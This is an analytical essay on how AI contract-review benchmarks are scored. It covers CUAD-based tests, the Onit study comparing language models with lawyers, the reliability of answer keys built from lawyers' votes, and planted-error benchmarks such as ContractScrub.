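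When Hendrycks and colleagues first tested models on CUAD, they instead counted an answer as a match if its Jaccard overlap with the marked text was at least 0.5. This rule would accept the first three answers in the table and reject the whole contract. It would also accept clause 9.2 with "three months" changed to "twelve months", since the overlap would be 16/18, or 0.89. ContractEval would reject that answer because it no longer contains the marked text.

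Jaccard overlap can also give a model a low score for following instructions. The model is told to return sentences, but some of the annotators' marks are fragments. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the mark for the effective date is just "August 10, 2007". If the contract's sentence were "This Agreement takes effect on August 10, 2007", a model that returned the whole sentence would be following the prompt, but its overlap would be only 3/8, or 0.38.

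Tekin counts 2,643 marked passages for the 1,244 questions, an average of more than two per question. Liu and colleagues also do not explain whether an answer to a question with several marked passages must contain all of them. If it must, a model that finds two of three relevant passages gets no more credit than one that finds none.

### Different measures, different winners

The table gives the scores of six of the 19 models, with the imaginary program added for comparison.

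| Model | F1 | F2 | Jaccard overlap | False-denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.435 | 0.072 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.472 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking) | 0.540 | 0.512 | 0.391 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.458 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.506 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.311 | 0.000 |
| Whole contract every time | 0.459 | 0.679 | Close to 0 | 0.000 |

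GPT-4.1 is far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on F1, but Gemini has the higher overlap and makes far fewer false denials. Liu and colleagues don't print precision and recall, which would explain this, but anyone can recover them from F1 and F2. If P is precision and R is recall, then:

1/P + 1/R = 2/F1

1/P + 4/R = 5/F2

If the scores pool all the questions, GPT-4.1 has a precision of about 0.60 and a recall of 0.69, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 for Gemini. Gemini therefore finds slightly more of the marked clauses in full, but it scores lower overall because it quotes something for about 48 percent of the questions that have no marked clause, while GPT-4.1 does so for about 20 percent.

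A lawyer would get about 14 irrelevant answers per contract from Gemini and 6 from GPT-4.1. But Gemini wrongly reports that a clause is absent about 14 times in the whole test, compared with about 88 times for GPT-4.1. A lawyer who plans to read every quoted passage anyway might well prefer Gemini, despite its lower F1.

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, never falsely denies a clause, which Liu and colleagues call impressive. But the same calculation gives it a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.31. It avoids false denials because it rarely reports that a clause is missing, and it quotes something for about 84 percent of the questions with no marked clause. When a clause is present, it usually quotes the wrong text or only part of the right text. The false-denial rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

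The choice of measure also affects advice on how to use a model. Several Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason step by step before answering. Turning it on lowered the F1 of Qwen3 14B from 0.473 to 0.387 but raised its overlap from 0.400 to 0.421.

Averages over all 41 clause types also hide large differences between types. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law and parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property, which matter more to most clients. The low scores are based on few examples, since by Tekin's count uncapped liability appears in 13 of the 102 contracts and joint ownership in 7. One contract has a source code escrow clause (which leaves a copy of a program's code with a third party), and none has a price restriction.

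Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models perform about as well as junior legal assistants. No assistants took the test, so the study has no data to support this comparison.

### Answering when there is nothing to find

Tekin's September 2026 study examines false alarms from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller type of language model, in a version trained on CUAD to pick out passages. For each clause type, Tekin set a confidence cutoff meant to find 90 percent of the marked passages in 62 of the training contracts. In the 102 test contracts, the model found 82.2 percent of the marked passages, but its precision was only 8.2 percent. It returned at least one passage for 1,335 (45.4 percent) of the 2,938 questions with no marked clause. These questions produced almost two-thirds of all the passages it returned.

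Tekin stresses that the results cover one old model and one way of setting the cutoffs. Still, 45 percent is close to the 48 percent estimated above for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions. Favoring recall can cause a high rate of false alarms, as can a weak model.

The study also shows that precision can mislead about how much irrelevant text a reviewer would have to read. Of the passages the model returned, 20.3 percent matched a mark, more than twice the precision. The figures differ because the model often returned several overlapping versions of the same passage. CUAD's precision counts a marked passage once, however many versions match it, but counts each wrong passage separately.

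A perfect record may prove little when there are few cases. The model made no false alarms on governing law, but only 19 test contracts lack that clause, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17 percent. Only 9 of the 41 clause types are present in at least 30 test contracts and absent from at least 30 others.

### Checking what the clause says

*LegalHalluLens* tests, on all 510 CUAD contracts, whether models that find the right clause also report its content correctly. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, extracted all 41 clause types, with three runs per model. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each extracted clause with the marked text. To pass, the two had to agree on:

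- numbers and units
- dates and periods
- modality, such as "shall" or "may"
- polarity, such as "permitted" or "prohibited"
- exceptions and conditions

The judge should therefore reject a model's quotation of clause 9.2 if it has "twelve months" instead of "three months" or leaves out "not", although neither change affects the Jaccard overlap much.

In 86 to 89 percent of cases, the models were right about whether a clause was present. But when they correctly reported that a clause was present, the judge rejected the content 51 to 57 percent of the time. The rejection rate was 65 to 74 percent for clauses about numbers or obligations, and 29 to 35 percent for those about dates and periods.

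Models with the same overall rejection rate could make opposite mistakes. The judge rejected about 52 percent of the clauses from both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B. Among the rejected clauses, GPT-5.2 had added a condition in 21 percent, while Qwen3-32B had left one out in 24 percent. *LegalHalluLens* considers added conditions the safer error where a missed obligation creates liability, because a reviewer can see and reject an added condition but has no text to check when one is missing.

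*LegalHalluLens* calls these rejections hallucinations, but their number probably overstates how often the models misreport a contract. The judge's prompt contains the extracted text and the marked text but not the contract, so if a model quotes a real exception that the annotators didn't mark, the judge can't distinguish it from an invented one. Such quotes are likely because the models were told to extract every passage that affects the clause, including exceptions, notice periods and cross-references.

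The results for individual clause types are consistent with this explanation. The judge rejected 89 percent of the extracted clauses on obligations after termination, which can be scattered across a contract, so annotators and models can easily choose different passages. It rejected 43 percent of those on the right to terminate without cause, which often takes up a single clause. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked the judge's verdicts against those of human experts, so it would be safer to read the rates as disagreement with the marked text.

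A second experiment suggests the same thing. A smaller model debated its own answers, playing several roles that challenged and defended each one. The debate cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but clauses rejected for their content only fell from 642 to 641. *LegalHalluLens* attributes the second result to the roles sharing assumptions, since one model played them all. But the debate would also have had little to correct if many of the rejected clauses were accurate quotations that differed from the annotators' marks.

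### Newer models and errors in the key

Most of the models in ContractEval date from the first half of 2025. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) tested three much newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, on a different task built from CUAD. They took the marked passages out of the contracts, pooled the resulting 8,306 clauses, and asked the models to find every clause of four types: exclusivity, obligations after termination, revenue sharing and governing law.

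On a sample of 100 clauses, half of them relevant, all three models had an F1 of 0.99. On half the pool, about 4,150 clauses, Opus 5.5 scored 0.84 and the two OpenAI models each scored 0.77. Recall was about 0.91 for all three, so most of the difference came from precision, which was 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and about 0.70 for the others.

Some of the false alarms were probably correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, review 100 clauses that the tested models had returned and the key did not list. It classified 59 of them as errors in the key. If the same share holds for all the apparent false alarms, Opus 5.5's precision was about 0.92 instead of 0.80. This estimate is rough because it relies on one model's classifications and a small sample.

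The $2 million answer key contains many mistakes because clauses often belong to more than one type. For example, a supplier might have to open its books to the buyer until two years after the contract ends. If the annotators marked this clause only under audit rights, a model that also lists it as an obligation after termination is right, but its precision score falls. Such gaps in the key hardly affected scores when models were weak, but they can account for more than half of the apparent false alarms from models as good as these.

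The scores can't be compared with those in ContractEval, because the newer models only had to sort passages that annotators had already picked out. Other results reported for CUAD come from still different tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, uses a version that gives the model a single clause and asks a yes-or-no question about it. A high score on that version doesn't show that a model can find the clause in a hundred-page contract.

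*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to ContractEval. The researchers work at Onit, whose own model came first in the test. Models received 24 complete contracts and filled in 26 fields for each. At least two lawyers had reviewed every contract, and a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. For most types of field, an answer could count as correct if its quotation overlapped with text the lawyers had marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.820, Claude Opus 4.6 0.817 and GPT-5.4 0.779. These scores are well above GPT-4.1's 0.641 in ContractEval, but the matching rule is more lenient and the fields are different, so the gap doesn't show how much models have improved.

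### Finding a clause and judging its risk

ContractEval describes its task as identifying legal risk, but a model can get a perfect score without identifying any. Several of the 41 clause types, such as the contract's name and date, are not risks, and the list omits some common sources of trouble. CUAD has no type for payment deadlines, so a model gets no credit for noticing that the customer has 60 days to pay when the playbook allows 45. It also has no type for contradictions between clauses. ContractScrub, a later benchmark, tests for such defects by planting errors in CUAD contracts.

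When a clause is absent, the answer key records only that there is nothing to quote. If a services contract has no cap on liability, for example, "no related clause" is the correct answer and counts as a true negative. Yet the missing cap, which benefits the buyer, may be the most serious problem in the contract for the supplier, and a review written for the supplier would have to include it.

The same is true of clauses that are present. For clause 9.2, the key records that the contract caps the supplier's liability, and where. It doesn't record whether a cap of three months' fees is too low, because the annotators marked the contracts without a client or a playbook. Two models could quote the clause in full and earn the same score, even if one would warn the buyer about it and the other would call it standard. To tell the models apart, an answer key needs a judgment on the clause from lawyers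 who know which party they represent.

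## Senior lawyers' majority vote as the answer key

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) used senior lawyers' majority vote as the answer key. The senior lawyers knew which party's side to take and decided whether each contract met the checkpoints in a playbook. The researchers then scored junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six language models against the majority's answers.

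The study came out in January 2024 and the models it tested are obsolete, but its conclusion that models can match human reviewers is still cited. Lincoln and colleagues, who work at the same company, Onit, cite it in 2026 and call their own kind of model "human-comparable", although their test included no human reviewers.

### How the senior lawyers set the key

The test used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, with names and sensitive details replaced. Each contract came with a playbook and a short description of the two parties, including their size, history and the product or service involved. The reviewers took the supplier's side in half of the contracts and the buyer's in the other half.

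For each checkpoint, a senior lawyer recorded whether the contract met it and which passage settled the question. If the contract contained nothing relevant, the lawyer recorded that instead. The answer key consisted of the verdicts and passages that most of the senior lawyers chose.

Junior lawyers did the same work, as did reviewers at legal process outsourcers (LPOs), which take on routine legal work at low rates. The models received the whole of each contract, along with the description and the playbook. Martin and colleagues also tried giving models only selected passages, as the construction system did, but found that this removed too much context. Each model returned a verdict, the supporting passage, an explanation and any assumptions it had made. The study scored only the verdicts and the passages, so a poor explanation did not lower a model's score.

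Martin and colleagues don't state how many people were in any of the three groups, how many checkpoints the playbook contained, or how they handled ties among the senior lawyers' votes. They also don't explain whether a group's score is the average of its members' scores or the score of its majority verdict, which would usually be higher.

### A near tie on the verdicts

| Reviewer | Verdict: precision | Verdict: recall | Verdict: F1 | Location: precision | Location: recall | Location: F1 |
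|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcers | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.915 | 0.666 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.575 | 0.686 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.876 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.958 | 0.723 | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.743 | 0.907 | 0.817 | 0.812 | 0.517 | 0.631 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.723 | 0.917 | 0.809 | 0.911 | 0.569 | 0.701 |
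| PaLM 2 | 0.617 | 0.831 | 0.708 | 0.563 | 0.378 | 0.452 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.531 | 0.864 | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

The outsourcers, GPT-4-1106 and the junior lawyers scored almost the same on the verdicts. The test had only ten contracts, and Martin and colleagues give no margins of error, so the scores don't show which of the three was best.

Precision and recall differ more, but they are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear which verdict counts as a positive. If a positive means "there is an issue", GPT-4-1106 missed 9 percent of the issues. If it means "the checkpoint is met", 16.5 percent of the checkpoints that GPT-4-1106 passed were issues it had missed. An appendix says the models tended to report no issue where one existed, and that they favored precision over recall. But five of the six models have higher recall than precision on the verdicts, which fits a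 tendency to miss issues only if a positive means "met". A client who mainly wants to avoid missed issues would choose differently depending on which meaning is right.

In one of the appendix's two examples of missed issues, the playbook required written consent for any publicity. The contract let one party include the other's name and logo in its customer lists without consent, so the senior lawyers judged the requirement "not met". Claude 2.1 overlooked this exception, which is in the same sentence as the general rule, and passed the clause.

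In the other example, the playbook required "immediate written notice" of a data breach, and the clause required each party to "promptly notify" the other. The senior lawyers' verdict was "not met" because the clause doesn't require the notice to be in writing. PaLM 2's output was that the contract required immediate written notice, which misstates the clause. The answer key is more doubtful here than in the publicity example, because commercial contracts often contain a general clause requiring all notices to be in writing, and this contract would arguably meet the writing requirement if it had one. Martin and colleagues print only the breach clause, so readers can't check whether it did.

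### Finding the clause behind the verdict

Every reviewer scored lower on locating issues than on verdicts. The location score is the study's closest measure of traceability, because a correct verdict can still cite the wrong clause. Martin and colleagues accept that weak location scores could keep models from marking up contracts on their own.

The answer key may be partly responsible for the junior lawyers' low recall on location, which was only 0.542. They got most of the verdicts right, which would be difficult without reading the relevant text. A contract might define "fees" in clause 1, cap liability at three months' fees in clause 9 and lift the cap for data breaches in a schedule. A reviewer who cites the schedule may have understood the cap as well as one who cites clause 9. Martin and colleagues don't explain how closely a passage had to match the key. Voting also works less well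 for passages than for verdicts, because three lawyers who each cite a different passage produce no majority.

Martin and colleagues conclude that models now work at the same level of quality as outsourcers, but no single model matched the outsourcers on both verdicts and location. GPT-4-1106 matched them on verdicts but trailed them by 0.084 on location. GPT-4-32k trailed the outsourcers by 0.054 on verdicts and by 0.03 on location, a gap that Martin and colleagues call trivial.

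### What a review costs

Martin and colleagues timed each review and took lawyers' hourly rates from a survey of in-house salaries and from Onit's own market data. Dividing the cost by the time gives the hourly rates in the last column.

| Reviewer | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyer | 43.5 | $75.92 | $105 |
| Junior lawyer | 56.2 | $74.26 | $79 |
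| Outsourcer | 201.0 | $36.85 | $11 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 4.7 | $0.25 | |
| GPT-4-32k | 2.1 | $1.24 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | $0.05 | |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.1 | $0.02 | |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.6 | $0.02 | |
| PaLM 2 | 0.7 | $0.03 | |

A senior lawyer's review costs only $1.66 more than a junior's, because senior lawyers work faster. If three senior lawyers built the answer key, it cost about $228 per contract. These figures are based on hourly rates that are low for lawyers. At the $500 an hour that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed when they valued CUAD, one senior lawyer's review would cost $362.

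The abstract reports a cost reduction of 99.97 percent, which compares a junior lawyer, at $74.26, with a model that costs 2 cents. Martin and colleagues attribute the 2 cents to the fastest model, but their own table lists the fastest model, PaLM 2, at 3 cents. The 2-cent models are the two versions of Claude, and both scored lower than the junior lawyers on verdicts. GPT-4-1106, which matched the junior lawyers, cost 25 cents, a saving of 99.7 percent over a junior lawyer and 99.3 percent over an outsourcer.

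The corrected saving is still very large, but the table leaves out costs that matter more than a few cents. Writing and testing the prompts took 16 hours on average, and Martin and colleagues say instructing human reviewers takes about as long. Suppose a senior lawyer does this preparation in both cases, for about $1,680. For a batch of ten contracts, preparation adds $168 to each review, and GPT-4-1106's saving over a junior lawyer drops to 31 percent. For a thousand contracts, it adds $1.68 and the saving is 97 percent. If the senior lawyer also spends ten minutes checking each report, whether the model or the junior lawyer wrote it, the saving on a thousand contracts is about 79 percent.

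Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the price of a review has not clearly fallen. Lincoln and colleagues paid between $0.15 and $0.46 per contract for the five models they tested from large AI companies. Onit's own model cost $0.147 when it handled contracts one at a time and $0.018 when it handled all 24 together. The comparison is loose because the contracts and the task were different.

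Onit sells software to legal departments, so it benefits from a headline about savings of 99.97 percent. Discover Magazine's *Robolawyers Are As Good As Humans, Say Researchers* mentions that Onit funded the research. The company's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and any reader can use the cost table to correct the headline. Onit's own promotion of the study, *AI-Powered Contract Review Outperforms Traditional Legal Teams*, calls the senior lawyers' assessments "the gold standard", but their quality is harder to check than the headline.

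### Agreement among the reviewers

Martin and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Cronbach's alpha. The senior lawyers, who set the answer key, had the lowest alpha, 0.72. The junior lawyers had 0.77, the outsourcers had a perfect 1.0, and all the reviewers together had 0.92.

Alpha comes from psychological testing, where it measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. In this study, the reviewers take the place of the questions, and the checkpoints take the place of the people. If all the reviewers' verdicts vary to the same extent, alpha depends only on the number of reviewers, k, and the average correlation between pairs of reviewers, r:

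α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation is 1 when two reviewers always give the same verdict, and 0 when one reviewer's verdicts are no guide to the other's.

Suppose the average correlation between reviewers is 0.46. Cronbach's alpha is then 0.72 for three reviewers, 0.77 for four and 0.88 for nine, even though any two reviewers disagree just as often. Alpha rises because it measures the reliability of the panel's combined score, and combining more scores evens out individual quirks. For this reason, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) criticizes psychologists for using alpha to measure agreement.

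Without the group sizes, the alphas therefore can't show that senior lawyers agree less than junior ones. Three senior lawyers and four junior lawyers who agreed equally well would produce almost exactly the reported values. Martin and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers vary more in their approach, which may be true, but one extra junior lawyer would explain the gap just as well. They also describe the overall alpha of 0.92 as a very strong consensus. If there were nine reviewers, an average correlation of 0.57 between reviewers would be enough to produce it.

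Constant differences between lawyers also don't lower alpha, so it is 1 even if one lawyer rates every problem two points more serious than another does. Yes-or-no verdicts can't differ in this way, so the outsourcers must have given identical verdicts on every checkpoint.

Yet the outsourcers scored only 0.874 against the key. Whenever one of them disagreed with it, they all did. They may have made the same mistakes because they followed the same procedure, or the senior lawyers' majority may have been wrong. Martin and colleagues don't report how the senior lawyers voted on these checkpoints. A unanimous vote would suggest that the outsourcers were wrong, but a two-to-one vote would not show which group was wrong. Kramer and colleagues note a similar problem in research on faces, where people largely agree on which strangers look trustworthy or competent, but there is little evidence that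 they are right.

Kramer and colleagues describe two other measures that would have been more useful here. One compares each rater with the average of all the others, which for contracts would mean scoring each senior lawyer against the majority of the remaining senior lawyers. The junior lawyers' score of 0.860 would put them level with the senior lawyers if a typical senior lawyer scored 0.86, but well behind if a typical senior lawyer scored 0.97.

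For the other measure, raters judge the same material twice, because someone whose own judgments vary can't agree reliably with anyone else. Having the senior lawyers review a few of the contracts again some weeks later would have helped separate careless slips from real differences of opinion.

### The ceiling that a fallible key imposes

A majority vote corrects some individual mistakes but not all of them. Suppose three senior lawyers vote independently on whether a contract meets each checkpoint, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

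0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The key is therefore right on 89.6 percent of the checkpoints. A flawless reviewer would disagree with it on the other 10.4 percent and score 89.6 percent. A model could score higher only by repeating some of the lawyers' mistakes, and it would score 100 percent if it copied all of them.

The key also makes it harder to tell good reviewers from very good ones. If the key is right with probability K, the reviewer is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then:

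score = a × K + (1 − a) × (1 − K)

The last term counts the cases where the reviewer and the key are both wrong, because they then agree if only two verdicts are possible. With K at 0.896, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time scores 73.8 percent, and one who is right 95 percent of the time scores 85.6 percent. A score of 87 percent would mean that the reviewer was right about 97 percent of the time, more often than the key.

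These figures can't be applied directly to GPT-4-1106, because its 0.871 is an F1 score and the senior lawyers' accuracy is unknown. But they do show that a score in the high eighties could come from either an almost perfect reviewer or a worse one that shares the lawyers' mistakes.

The ceiling is lower if the lawyers share mistakes. Suppose all three misread the same 10 percent of the checkpoints, and on the rest each is independently right 88.9 percent of the time. Each lawyer is still right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 86.9 percent of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy and the ceiling is 80 percent.

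A larger panel helps only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent lawyers are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 94.2 percent of the time. But if a checkpoint is so difficult that each lawyer has only a 40 percent chance of getting it right, the majority vote is right 35 percent of the time with three lawyers and 32 percent with five.

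The key would be more informative if it recorded the votes as well as the winning verdict. In the example with three lawyers, the vote is unanimous on 52 percent of the checkpoints, and a unanimous verdict is right 98.5 percent of the time. A two-to-one verdict is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single lawyer's. Researchers could score a model separately on unanimous and split checkpoints to show how many of its apparent mistakes are on checkpoints where the key is less reliable.

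Lincoln and colleagues instead used a senior lawyer as a referee. For yes-or-no questions, two lawyers and a referee produce the same verdicts as a majority vote of three, but the referee reads only the disputed items. If the first two lawyers are each right 80 percent of the time, they disagree on 32 percent of the checkpoints. A referee who is right on 90 percent of those would bring the key's accuracy to 92.8 percent. Lincoln and colleagues left measuring their lawyers' agreement to future work, so the quality of their key is also unknown.

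### Why lawyers overestimate agreement

The calculations above assume that every checkpoint has one right answer. When the wording of a contract or playbook is ambiguous, two careful lawyers can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Each may also believe that nearly all their colleagues would agree with them. Psychologists call this false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how widely others share one's views.

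Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, tested for this bias with two stories about insurance. In one, workers developed a lung disease from contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused it. In the other, dynamite used in building a ski lodge shook and damaged a neighboring house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Courts had reached conflicting decisions in similar cases. Each participant read one story, answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", and estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

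The first participants were 120 people waiting in line at a concession stand in a park. On pollution, 45 percent said yes and 42 percent said no, but on average each group expected more than 60 percent to agree with it. The results for earth movement were similar. The bias did not depend on whether a "yes" helped the insurer or the policyholder, so it did not come from sympathy with one side.

The researchers then gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference.

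| Judges' answer | Share who gave it | Share they expected to agree, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Pollution: no | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 27.3% | 77.2% |
| Earth movement: yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| Earth movement: no | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 6.5% | 79.0% |

The judges agreed with each other more than the people in the park did, but they still overestimated their agreement by an average of 26 percentage points on pollution and 15 on earth movement. The judges who answered "no" on earth movement estimated almost perfectly, but this may have been luck. Judges expected about 70 to 80 percent of their colleagues to agree with them whatever they answered, and 71 percent happened to answer "no".

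Solan and colleagues explain the disagreement by how people use categories. Everyone counts a table as furniture, but people disagree about a lamp. Similarly, nobody doubts that a mudslide is earth movement, but a tremor from dynamite is a borderline case. Readers who have settled on an answer get no sign that others have drawn the line elsewhere. Warning them about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people showed the bias even after the researchers had told them about it.

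These results don't show how large the bias is among lawyers who review contracts. The judges answered a short questionnaire about two stories that Solan and colleagues had chosen because courts disagreed on such cases. Most checkpoints are easier; for example, a panel will rarely split on whether payment is due within 45 days.

People can easily mistake a borderline case for a clear one. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment online with 1,380 members of the public and 46 sets of insurance stories. In one disputed story, a policy covered damage "from" strong winds, and the wind drove waves from a lake into a house. On stories like this, participants overestimated agreement by 15 percentage points on average.

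The researchers had also written stories that they thought clearly fell outside the policy, but only 72 percent of the answers to these were "no". Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they probably showed some false consensus bias when they wrote the stories. A playbook author can make the same mistake by writing a checkpoint that seems to have only one meaning, and a senior lawyer can make it by voting "not met" without noticing that a colleague could reasonably vote the other way.

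Solan and colleagues advise judges to treat disagreement among courts as evidence that a contract's wording is ambiguous, and consider it better evidence than any one judge's confidence. An answer key could do the same by marking a checkpoint as unclear when the senior lawyers are split and giving credit to a report that explains both readings. In the Onit study, a model could list its assumptions but still had to choose between "met" and "not met". If it chose the minority's reading, it lost the mark, however well it had explained the ambiguity.

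## Errors planted in contracts: ContractScrub and related tests

When researchers plant errors in a contract, they don't need a majority vote, which settles a disputed checkpoint without showing who was right. For example, a researcher who changes "45 days" to "60 days" in one clause but leaves "45 days" in another knows where the contradiction is and can check whether a reviewer finds it.

Software engineers do something similar when they put bugs into a program to see whether their tests catch them. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) applies the method to a contract for the sale of a company's shares. In one place the contract gives the seller 100 percent of the shares, and the researchers changed a warranty to give the seller only 90 percent. Their program, ContractCheck, detected all five inconsistencies they planted. But the same people chose the defects and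 wrote the program's checks, so the test doesn't show how many defects of other kinds the program would miss.

A researcher who plants a defect in a contract knows what changed, but may be wrong to think the change does harm. If the researcher deletes a notice period from clause 14 but a schedule contains the same period, the contract still works. Clerical errors, such as a reference to the wrong clause, are the hardest to dispute.

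### The last read before signing

Once the parties have agreed on terms, a lawyer usually reads the contract one more time for slips, a step called scrubbing. Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026) present *ContractScrub*, which they describe as the first benchmark for this task. Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, worked through 44 contracts from CUAD, recorded the defects they found and inserted more, producing 3,014 items in nine categories.

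The categories include misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. These invented extracts, which build on the liability clause used earlier, contain one of each:

> 1.4 "Fees" means the monthly charges set out in Schedule 2.
>
> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim.
>
> 9.3 Clause 9.2 does not apply to a breach of clause 11.
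>
> 11 Insurance
>
> 12 Confidentiality
>
> 14.1 Either party may end this Agreement on thirty (60) days' notice.

Clause 9.2 has "fees" with a small f, so it may not refer to the monthly charges defined in clause 1.4. If the buyer also paid $50,000 to have the software installed, the parties could argue about whether that sum raises the cap. Clause 9.3 was meant to lift the cap for breaches of confidentiality, but it still refers to clause 11. Confidentiality moved to clause 12 when someone inserted a clause on insurance. The cap could therefore apply if the buyer's secrets leaked, even though the buyer had negotiated an exception. In clause 14.1, the number written in words does not match the figure.

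A reader can spot the mistake in clause 14.1 from that clause alone. Finding the other two requires reading beyond clauses 9.2 and 9.3, and in a real contract the definition may be fifty pages away. A system that gives the model only a few selected clauses, as the construction system did, would be poorly suited to this work.

### What a recall of 0.60 means

ContractScrub's headline measure is macro-average recall. The scorer calculates recall separately for each category and then takes the plain average:

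macro-average recall = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₉) / 9

Macro-averaged recall counts each category equally, however many defects it contains. Suppose a test has 100 wrong references, 40 misused terms and 10 inconsistencies, and a model finds 90, 20 and 1 of them. It has found 111 of 150 defects, or 74 percent, but its recall in the three categories is 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, for a macro-average of 0.50. A model therefore can't earn a high score by finding only the most common kind of defect, and a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that it found 60 percent of all defects.

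According to the abstract of *ContractScrub* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, only one model scored above 0.60. The abstract that Bang and colleagues posted on August 20, 2026, has almost the same sentence, but with a figure of 0.75. Neither abstract names the model or explains the change.

*Thomson*, also from August 2026, has scores for named models. The table gives some of them, as percentages, beside the same models' scores on a multiple-choice bar exam.

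| Model | ContractScrub | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 95.9 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9 | 86.8 |

Two models in this table score above 60, and none scores near 75. Different settings or a different selection of models could explain that. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, so it doesn't show how well the best current models scrub a contract.

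Bar exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model scrubs contracts. All seven models score within about 9 points of each other on the exam, but their ContractScrub scores are spread over 24 points, and the model with the best exam score comes third. The exam tests legal reasoning on short sets of facts, while scrubbing requires tracking every definition and cross-reference in a long document, even though most of them are correct.

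Thomson-1.0-Large is Qwen3.5 397B with further training, so that training raised the score by about 15 points. Thomson Reuters created both the model and ContractScrub, and the two papers share four authors. *Thomson* nevertheless lists ContractScrub among "independently developed public evaluations". The model still finished behind three competitors.

### Contradictions written by a machine

Experienced lawyers are expensive, and 44 contracts is a small collection. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant the errors instead. The original contracts came from CUAD and from ContractNLI, which is mainly confidentiality agreements. The process produced 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 changes.

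The planted defects are of five types: ambiguity, omission, misaligned terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Each type has two versions, making ten categories. In one version, the change conflicts with another part of the contract. For example, one section might require the company to keep data for five years while another requires it to delete the data within two. In the other version, the change conflicts with a law, and the model that makes the change must cite the law and supply two links to its text.

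Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote the changes. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the cited law or the related clauses to check whether each change was a strong contradiction, and discarded the changes it rejected.

The human checks were much more limited than the word "expert" in the paper might suggest. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were relevant to real contracts, and three experts in natural language processing judged the individual changes. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that these three reviewed 25 percent of the dataset, or 13,275 instances, but a quarter of the dataset's 23,955 instances is only about 6,000. The three reviewers accepted 98.58 percent of the changes they reviewed as meaningful contradictions, and kappa for each pair of reviewers was between 0.97 and 0.99.

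That agreement is very high. If each reviewer accepted about 98.58 percent of the changes, chance agreement would be 97.2 percent, and a kappa of 0.97 would mean that two reviewers disagreed on fewer than one change in a thousand. Lawyers would be unlikely to agree this often on thousands of ambiguous clauses, given that they disagree about whether dynamite causes "earth movement".

Some examples in the prompts given to Gemini suggest that lawyers would have objected more often. In one, a section makes the vendor responsible for product warranties, and a later section has the manufacturer process warranty claims. The prompt presents this as a contradiction, but a vendor can be responsible for a warranty while the manufacturer processes the claims. In another, the original requires contractors to comply with local zoning laws, and the altered version requires only "reasonable efforts". The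 new wording is weaker, but zoning law applies whatever the contract provides. A buyer's lawyer might want the stronger promise back without thinking the clause was illegal.

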